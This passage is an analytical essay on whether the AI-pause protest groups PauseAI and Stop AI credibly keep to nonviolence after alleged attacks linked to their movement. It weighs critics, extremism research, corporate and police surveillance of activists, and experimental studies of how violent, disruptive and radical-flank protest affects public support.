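| Detection | Flagged an ambiguous message and warned its author, but took no further reported action | Called the police about Kirchner, but only after the alleged assault |
| Costly enforcement | Cut ties with PauseAI US over insults; no public case of a violent leader | Expelled a cofounder, but kept Reichstadter for about a year after his remark |
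| Awkward facts | Admitted deleting the suspect's messages, but did not date its warning to him | Admitted staying in touch with Kirchner, but called him only a member |
| Conduct over time | Lawful protests since 2023 | Peaceful blockades since 2024, one alleged assault and some abusive language |

Both groups' rules give outsiders reason to believe their commitments. The groups had banned jokes about violence by about the end of 2024, nearly a year before Kirchner's alleged assault, so neither invented its commitment in response to that scandal. PauseAI deserves more credit because its rules are more detailed and include a procedure for handling reports.

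It is harder to judge a group fairly on whether it detects dangerous members. Suppose one of a chat server's 5,000 users is planning an attack. Even excellent moderators, with a 90% chance of flagging him and a 1% chance of flagging any harmless user, would flag about 50 harmless people, so anyone they flagged would almost certainly be innocent. PauseAI's failure to recognise the suspect as dangerous is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. It is fairer to criticise PauseAI for apparently not asking him what he meant, since a moderator had already picked out his message.

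Stop AI had an easier task because it was small. It once had about four full-time members and 15 or so part-time volunteers, according to Techdirt, citing The Register, and its core members shared a house. The members had heard Kirchner talk about death and arrest for more than a year, but he had mostly talked about what he was willing to suffer, which his friends could easily have taken for devotion. They acted within days after he allegedly hurt someone.

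Stop AI has given stronger evidence than PauseAI that it enforces its commitments, because it has faced the harder case. It expelled one of its founders and publicly explained why. PauseAI banned the Altman suspect when he was already in custody, and gave up nothing by doing so. PauseAI's break with PauseAI US lost it an ally and shows that its leaders will act against a prominent person, but the dispute was over insults. Nobody knows how they would treat a close colleague who threatened someone.

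Both groups disclosed facts that their critics could use against them. John Sherman, the podcast host who had interviewed Kirchner, instead removed the interview from YouTube and the podcast platforms after Kirchner disappeared, along with a documentary he had made with Stop AI. He publicly begged Kirchner not to hurt anyone, and he may have wanted to avoid spreading the views of a man in crisis. But the deletions made it harder for outsiders to check what the movement had been telling people, although Weiss-Blatt had kept copies. Sherman was not acting for PauseAI or Stop AI, so the deletions should not count against either group.

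PauseAI has the better record. Its protests have been lawful for more than three years, and neither Weiss-Blatt's article nor her interview with Goldman mentions any violence at them. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because attacks are rare. A group with a one in ten chance each year of producing an attacker would have a 73% chance of going three years without one.

Stop AI's record is worse, and Kirchner is only part of the reason. Its social media account called Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, a "pro-extinction murderer", although many people on that forum fear extinction as much as Stop AI does. Outsiders can read the current leaders' posts to check whether they keep their promise of nonviolent statements. A year without such insults would be modest evidence that the new leadership is different.

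### Critics and extremism researchers

In early December 2024, Weiss-Blatt asked on Twitter, "Is the StopAI movement creating the next Unabomber?" The Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, killed three people with mail bombs in a campaign against modern technology. Less than a year after the tweet, OpenAI locked down its offices because of Stop AI's cofounder. Weiss-Blatt deserves credit for warning publicly and naming the right group.

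Her explanation, that talk of doom radicalises vulnerable people, is less certain than her prediction. Kirchner fits it imperfectly because he was one of the people talking about doom. The suspect in the Altman case fits it better because he was young, frightened and on the edge of the movement. But his lawyer says he was psychotic, and he may have been afraid before he found the groups.

Weiss-Blatt also thinks the fears are imaginary, and much of the disagreement is about whether they are. If AI is not going to kill anyone, warnings of extinction do no good, and even a tiny risk of inspiring an attack is a reason to stop them. But if the danger is real, silence could kill far more people than the occasional attacker. An engineer who believes a dam is about to burst should tell the people living below it, even if one of them might assault the dam's manager.

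People who warn about AI should choose their words carefully. While promoting the October 2024 blockade, Reichstadter wrote of OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead." This goes far beyond warning that AI is dangerous, because it accuses OpenAI's staff of wanting a massacre. Few people in the movement believe that, and the accusation might make a reader feel entitled to retaliate. Groups could drop such accusations without softening their predictions.

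Mauro Lubrano, who is more sympathetic to the groups, warned against conflating reformers with violent extremists. He also told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups like PauseAI. He cited the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence in the early nineteenth century after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery.

Critics can also cite Lubrano's own research. In a piece for the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, he lists an apocalyptic outlook among the features of anti-technology extremism, and PauseAI and Stop AI also predict a catastrophe. But the extremists he describes believe that an apocalypse will replace the existing order with a new one, and some believe they are already at war. PauseAI wants to prevent the catastrophe and keep the existing order, including its parliaments and police, so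 its supporters have much less reason to attack society.

Veilleux-Lepage points out that fear of extinction differs from most grievances because the harm has not happened yet. People will turn to violence over it only if they find the threat credible and believe that legitimate ways to stop it have closed. By this account, PauseAI adds to the risk by telling people that the threat is credible, but it is less dangerous than a group that offered only that warning, because it also tells them that a pause is achievable and that they can help by writing to a politician.

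Veilleux-Lepage builds his theory from historical cases and does not test it on data, so it is not a finding about either group. He raises the objection that hundreds of millions of people have some grievance about AI, while fewer than a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over it. He answers that grievances are necessary for such violence but not sufficient. That seems right, but it means the theory can't identify the attackers or measure how much a particular slogan matters.

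AI executives and boosters, like activists, might make people desperate. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, includes AI executives among those whose apocalyptic talk may create an urge to act, quoting Altman's testimony to the Senate that the technology could "go quite wrong". Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that experts also blame boosters who describe the spread of AI as inevitable. If Veilleux-Lepage is right, talk of inevitability may be especially harmful, because it implies to frightened people that politics cannot help them.

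GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), also by Abrams, quotes a survey study that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. This supports Weiss-Blatt a little, but fear may not be the cause. The same people may be inclined to both, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both. The association also doesn't show whether the fear came from groups like PauseAI or from films like *The Terminator*, which have reached far more Americans.

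### Police and AI companies

The police and the companies have mostly not said whether they believe the groups, but their behaviour suggests that they are not relying on anyone's promises.

In September 2026, Boguslaw reported in the American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. The report draws on job advertisements and a 2025 podcast in which Anthropic security managers described their work. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

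One of the managers said that during a business trip, a contractor, Samdesk, warned Anthropic that organisers had moved a protest forward. The company had about an hour to find another route, and took its executive into a hotel through a service entrance. This is weak evidence of whether Anthropic trusts protesters, because most companies would rather steer an executive around even a peaceful crowd.

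Anthropic also tracks individuals. It told The Wall Street Journal in July that it follows "concerning behavior over time" through what it calls a person-of-interest process. The newspaper reported that security staff had already been tracking several people later involved in incidents reported to the police. After the attack on Altman's home, it would be strange if an AI company did nothing of this kind. A similar process might have helped PauseAI's moderators connect one worrying message with the next.

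Anthropic's job advertisement for an intelligence specialist is harder to defend, because it listed "activism" alongside terrorism and crime among the global threats to investigate. Whoever wrote it may have been thinking of protesters blocking doors, which is a real problem for a security team, but the word also covers someone lawfully holding a placard. If Anthropic believes that most protesters are peaceful, it could have written "violent or unlawful activism".

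Boguslaw calls the company's approach "pre-crime", and Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) repeats the phrase. An Anthropic manager quoted by Boguslaw spoke of "predictive and preventative" security, which is a broader and more ordinary aim. The report's most serious example has no stated connection with protest. A man told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". Anthropic told the police but, citing its own policy, refused to show them the messages. The man later said he had been joking. Boguslaw objects that the company reported someone for his speech and then withheld the evidence. This is a fair complaint about due process, but it doesn't bear on whether activists keep their promises.

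Public authorities have sometimes monitored critics of AI more broadly. In *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) report on a document they obtained, which shows that police scan social media for posts opposing AI data centres. Opposing a data centre is legal and common, so most of what the police find this way will be useless for preventing violence.

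In September 2026 the US Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals through public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. The warning did not name any protests, but Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, infers that it was aimed at opponents of AI, because President Trump had begun posting two days earlier that such opposition was a conspiracy originating in China. If that is correct, the groups' nonviolence would not protect them, since peaceful protesters can still be accused of serving Beijing.

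Extremism researchers broadly agree that watching everyone is a mistake. Abrams wants authorities to focus on signs of violent intent and to distinguish people committed to nonviolence from the small minority who are not. Veilleux-Lepage warns that treating criticism of AI as a security threat would probably make violence more likely by convincing people that legitimate channels are closed. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* reports that the FBI has promised to prosecute violent attacks aggressively and that AI companies are hiring counter-terrorism experts. Lubrano told the outlet that there was a chance to avoid the errors made with other forms of extremism, but suggested that the response had not started well.

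Surveillance also does more immediate harm. In November 2025, OpenAI learned about Kirchner partly because activists called to tell a company they despise about a friend they cared about. They will be less willing to do that again if they think its security team keeps files on all of them. Companies should give protest groups a named contact for such calls and promise not to put callers on a list.

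Guards and cameras can't replace those calls. Veilleux-Lepage expects that as executives become harder to reach, attackers may turn to less protected people, such as researchers on open campuses or the local officials who approve data centres. A friend who notices someone planning violence can raise the alarm whoever the target is.

### Whether protest is an outlet

Organisers claim to do more than keep their own members peaceful. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI and PauseAI's April 2026 statement both suggest that a peaceful movement prevents violence by giving frightened people something else to do. If they are right, the groups' influence on strangers may be good overall, even if their warnings frighten some people.

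The best evidence for believing the commitments is indirect. *Fueling the fire* (2026) reports a survey of 1,713 American adults around the 2024 presidential election. Researchers asked people how angry they were, whether they thought public officials cared about their opinions, and whether they supported undemocratic or violent acts, such as sending threatening messages to party leaders. Anger was associated with support for such acts mainly among people who felt officials ignored them, according to PsyPost's *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored*.

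A movement might therefore make people's anger less dangerous by persuading them that politicians will listen. But the survey was about an election, not AI, and it measured what people supported rather than what they did. It also questioned each person only once, so it can't show that feeling ignored came first. Nor does attending marches necessarily make people feel heard, since someone who marches every month for a year and sees no new law may feel more ignored than when she started.

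The historical evidence has a similar limitation. In the decades after the Luddites, violence against machinery seems to have declined where governments introduced regulation and welfare, though Veilleux-Lepage notes that historians disagree about this. Abrams thinks the moratoriums on data centres that fourteen American states are considering may "release some of the pressure". Both examples suggest that getting results calms people down, but they don't show that protesting without results has the same effect.

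Kirchner is the clearest counterexample to the idea that protest is a safe outlet. He had blockades, interviews, a trial and housemates who shared his cause, and he allegedly still decided that nonviolence had failed. Stop AI may have encouraged him to expect too much. Morgan reports that by February 2026 its website stated that nonviolent movements "can meet their goals quickly" when enough people cooperate. If he believed this, a year of blockades with about twenty people could easily have looked like proof that the method did not work. Organisers who want protest to be a safe outlet should tell recruits that it will probably be slow.

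Peaceful marches don't settle the matter either, because they may attract people who were never likely to be violent. The novelist Robin Sloan joined a Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in July 2026 because he admired its precise demand for a conditional pause. He wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed at home if the message had just been "AI BAD". A crowd of people like Sloan will be calm even if marching has no calming effect. The demand may still help by giving frightened marchers a goal that companies could meet.

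Protest plausibly helps some people, particularly lonely ones who make friends and start to see progress. It may harm others by surrounding them with people who talk about extinction all day. Nobody knows which effect is larger, but PauseAI could find out more than anyone else has by randomly choosing which new volunteers get their introductory call and a place in a local group immediately and which wait three months. It could then survey both groups anonymously about how hopeless they feel and whether they think attacks on AI companies are ever justified. Attacks are far too rare to measure in such a study, but if the volunteers who waited were more despairing and more tolerant of violence, Sizemore's claim would have its first direct support.

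## What experiments show about distancing and public support

Nobody seems to have tested whether disavowing an attack helps an AI protest group convince the public that it is separate from the attacker. The nearest evidence comes from experiments and surveys about other movements, especially animal rights and climate, and most of it is about how people react to a group's tactics rather than to its public statements. It suggests that violence reduces a group's support, but researchers disagree about whether moderates gain or lose support when someone else in their movement uses more extreme tactics.

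### Violent and nonviolent protest compared

*Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 results covering 4,598 people. It looked at third parties, meaning people who take no active part in a movement but might come to support it. In a typical experiment, some participants read about a movement that protests peacefully, others read about one that uses violence, and all of them rate how much they support the movement they read about.

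The peaceful movements got more support, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.25. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. On a 1-to-7 support scale with a standard deviation of 1.6, for example, a d of 0.25 is a difference of 0.4 points. The average reader of the peaceful version would be more supportive than about 60% of those who read the violent one.

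The paper found a gap of 0.25 between nonviolent and violent protest in people's willingness to help. In the studies that also had a control group or baseline, nonviolence raised willingness to help by 0.17 and violence changed it by -0.03. Neither of these changes is statistically significant by the usual standard, although the first comes close (p = 0.09). So the paper gives fair evidence that nonviolence does better than violence, but much weaker evidence about whether peaceful protest attracts people or violence puts them off. One online summary mixes up the two comparisons, giving 0.25 as the effect of nonviolent protest and -0.04 as the effect of violent protest.

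The true gap may also be smaller than 0.25, because published studies found bigger effects than unpublished ones. Earlier results ranged from 0.04 to 0.43.

Orazani and colleagues define violence as intentionally inflicting physical harm on an opponent, and count roadblocks and peaceful occupations as nonviolent. By that definition Stop AI's blockades are nonviolent too, so the result doesn't help decide whether PauseAI is right to forbid them. In six more relevant experiments, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people identified less with a cause after extreme protests, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. But they counted a protest as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, a much broader category than sitting in front of a door.

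Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* reports a survey experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. Nonviolent tactics strongly increased support compared with violent ones, mainly because people thought nonviolence was morally better, not because they expected it to work. This suggests that PauseAI's later statement that attacks are morally wrong would appeal to the general public more than its earlier emphasis on reputation. The experiment is weaker evidence about how to persuade a potential attacker, whose moral views may be unusual.

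The public's disapproval of violence also depends on what the movement tried first. Orazani, Wohl and Leidner, in *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*, ran four experiments with about 450 people each. In the first three, which used imaginary movements in Bhutan and Britain, participants were more willing to support violence when they read that the movement had turned to it after nonviolence failed. PauseAI should be careful when it warns that without peaceful movements the world will be left with desperate individuals, because this comes close to the kind of story that made violence more acceptable to these participants.

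### Whether moderates gain from a radical flank

A movement's radical flank is its more extreme part. Its acts may help the movement's moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison, or harm them by convincing the public that the whole movement is dangerous.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the first, on animal rights, participants read about a group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied, and then all read the same description of a moderate group that held peaceful demonstrations outside factory farms. The radical version of the first group blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices, poured animal blood and entrails on streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers.

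The moderate group got slightly more support when the other group used radical tactics. Its average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and, on a different scale, from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment. The effect size (Cohen's d) was about 0.14 in both. The group that used radical tactics lost far more support than the moderate group gained. In the animal rights experiment, its support was 2.99, compared with 3.94 when it used moderate tactics.

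Radical aims made much less difference than radical tactics. But in the animal rights experiment, the moderate group gained 0.42 points when the other group combined radical tactics with moderate aims, and only 0.05 when that group also wanted to end all use of animals for food. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.064). If it is real, PauseAI may benefit less from the contrast with Stop AI, because Stop AI has more radical aims as well as more radical tactics.

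Simpson and colleagues warn that their design may encourage participants to contrast the groups, because they read about one right after the other. If more time had passed, people might have remembered only that animal rights activists throw blood, and thought worse of the moderates too.

Outside the laboratory, Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week trying to block the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026*. The fund, which pays for climate activism and so has an interest in the result, calculates that this rise represents about two million more supporters.

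The survey measured reactions to a real protest, but it could not show how opinion would have changed without the blockade. The annual UN climate summit was also taking place that fortnight, and might have raised support for environmental groups by itself. The researchers linked the gain to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil, which makes the summit a less likely explanation, but people who noticed the blockade may also have been following the summit.

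*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a much larger experiment, on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, that found no such gain. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and the researchers compared them with a control group. Extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme actions caused bigger losses. A more moderate climate group did not benefit.

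Sample size is unlikely to explain why the French researchers found no gain. If they divided people evenly among the five conditions, each condition had about 1,600 participants, enough to detect an effect as large as Simpson's almost every time. The French public may react differently, or the gain may depend on how researchers describe the two groups. The loss of support for policy is the more worrying result for PauseAI, because the group exists to get a treaty and can survive being slightly less popular.

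Smaller studies have had mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments in which people read invented newspaper articles, one set in Britain with 485 participants and one set in the United States with 455. In the British experiment, about a university's cuts to sustainable catering, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the American experiment, about fracking, it reduced support for the radicals instead.

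A team led by Nylund tested how 178 Australian students and 511 British adults reacted to blockades and spray paint. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that such tactics can alienate people from the activists, but that the researchers found no evidence of harm to the wider movement. This is weak evidence that the movement is unharmed, because a study with 511 people in two equal groups would miss an effect of 0.14 standard deviations about two times in three.

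PauseAI therefore can't count on benefiting from Stop AI's blockades. The blockades may not harm PauseAI itself, but the largest of these experiments suggests they do some harm to the cause the two groups share.

### Blame for other people's acts

Simpson's participants got a clear description of each group. Someone who reads that an "anti-AI activist" attacked Altman's home gets much less information. She may never have heard of PauseAI or Stop AI, so she has no moderate group to contrast with the attacker.

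Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates might create the contrast by openly dissociating themselves from a radical flank, and that their opponents could cancel the benefit by tying the two together. Much of the argument after the April 2026 attack fits that description. PauseAI listed things the suspect had not done for it, while commentators called him a PauseAI activist. But the researchers offer this only as a possibility, and in their experiments the moderate group never mentioned the radical one.

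Research on collective punishment suggests which groups are most at risk. *Why we sometimes punish the innocent* describes three experiments in which people were more willing to punish innocent members of a group for someone else's wrongdoing if the group seemed tightly knit. The effect was small (d = 0.18) in the third experiment, which had about 200 participants.

If this finding applies to protest groups, PauseAI was sensible to stress that its server was open to anyone. A group that vets volunteers, makes them sign a code and inspects their placards has more power to prevent violence, but it also looks more like a single unit. If one member attacked someone, the public might blame the others more than it would blame strangers who share a chat server. This is a poor reason to drop the rules, since the effect is small and the rules may prevent an attack.

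Another approach is to point out a double standard. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* discusses an intervention by Bruneau and colleagues on "collective blame hypocrisy", which asks people whether they blame their own group for its members' violence before asking whether they blame another group. A PauseAI supporter could similarly ask a critic who works in technology whether he feels responsible for everyone who posts on his company's forum. This might reduce blame by changing how the critic thinks about groups, and it doesn't require PauseAI to condemn anyone.

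Researchers could test disavowals directly and cheaply by showing 3,000 people a news report of the attack on Altman's home. A third would see nothing else, a third would also see a short condemnation by PauseAI, and a third would see the condemnation together with PauseAI's account of the suspect's 34 messages and the warning it gave him. With 1,000 people in each group, researchers would usually detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation. The fuller statement might well do worse than the short one, because it would tell many readers for the first time that the suspect had any connection with PauseAI. Even then, PauseAI would have good reason to publish it, but would know how much public support it lost by doing so.

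### What the experiments may miss

A violent movement may get its way by frightening people into silence. Laboratory experiments that ask people for their opinions after they read a news story would not measure this, because the participants are not afraid of anyone. The Loop's *What political violence does to citizens* describes a similar problem in research on attacks against politicians. Experiments keep finding almost no effect on citizens, yet young women say that witnessing political violence deters them from a political career, and people hesitate to post about politics online.

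This is a fair objection to any claim that violence never achieves anything. It matters less to a group deciding whether to distance itself from an attacker, because the group wants to know how the public will view the group itself. Fear is also of little use to PauseAI, which needs governments to keep to a treaty for years.

Natural experiments can measure what people do outside the laboratory, sometimes years later. *Do protests work?*, a review whose author had donated to PauseAI US and hoped to find that protests work, considers several that use rainfall. Rain keeps protesters at home for reasons unrelated to politics, so researchers can compare places where it rained unexpectedly with places that stayed dry. Rain on the day of the conservative Tea Party protests in 2009 cut the Republican vote share in the 2010 US midterm elections by about one percentage point. Wasow found that violent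 protests in the 1960s civil rights era backfired.

The method can give misleading results. In a study of the Black Lives Matter protests, rain a month before they began seemed to predict votes almost as well as rain during them, so the review's author excluded the result. Wasow's finding is more useful here because it agrees with the laboratory evidence despite using a completely different method. But it concerns riots in American cities, which differ greatly from an attack by one man with a petrol bomb.

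Publication bias may also make nonviolence look more effective than it is. Few researchers would want to report that violent protest works, and journals may be reluctant to publish that finding. The gap between published and unpublished studies in Orazani and colleagues' work is consistent with this. In radical-flank research, the bias could run the other way, because the finding that a group can benefit from the unpopular tactics of another group in its movement is surprising and therefore easier to publish.

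Activists and their critics should not treat disruption as violence when they cite these studies. Just Stop Oil's activists stopped traffic by climbing the gantries above a motorway and did not try to kill anyone, so a gain in support for Friends of the Earth is no evidence that PauseAI would benefit from an attack on an executive. Public disgust at arson also doesn't show that blocking a door is a mistake. *Social Change and Protests* (2023), a survey of experts by Apollo Surveys, found that 69% thought disruptive tactics were effective for causes with high public awareness and support, but only 30% thought so for well-known causes with little support. If PauseAI is right that most people already want a pause, these experts' opinions are some evidence that Stop AI's blockades could be effective.

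### Applying the results to small AI groups

The finding most likely to hold for AI activism is that a group that uses or praises violence loses support itself. Researchers have found this for several causes and in several countries, and there is no obvious reason AI would be an exception. The moral preference for nonviolence probably holds too, since it appeared across 33 countries.

Gains from a radical flank are much less likely to carry over to the AI safety and pause movements. Friends of the Earth was a household name in Britain long before Just Stop Oil's motorway blockade, so people who disliked Just Stop Oil could sympathize with Friends of the Earth instead. Many people will first hear of PauseAI in a story about a man who attacked a house. A casual reader could also easily confuse PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race.

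Evidence from mass movements is also hard to apply to AI protests. Orazani and colleagues cite historical data in which nonviolent campaigns facing a government crackdown were six times more likely than violent ones to reach their goals. Those campaigns could often draw huge crowds, while a few hundred people is a large turnout for an AI protest. Nonviolence may still be the better choice for a small group, but such a group can't expect the same rate of success.

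Finally, these studies mostly measure public opinion, but the AI groups also need to persuade a few thousand people inside AI companies and governments. An engineer who had to hide his badge on the way home in November 2025 may react far more strongly to a threat, and to the group's response, than someone who reads about it in an online survey.
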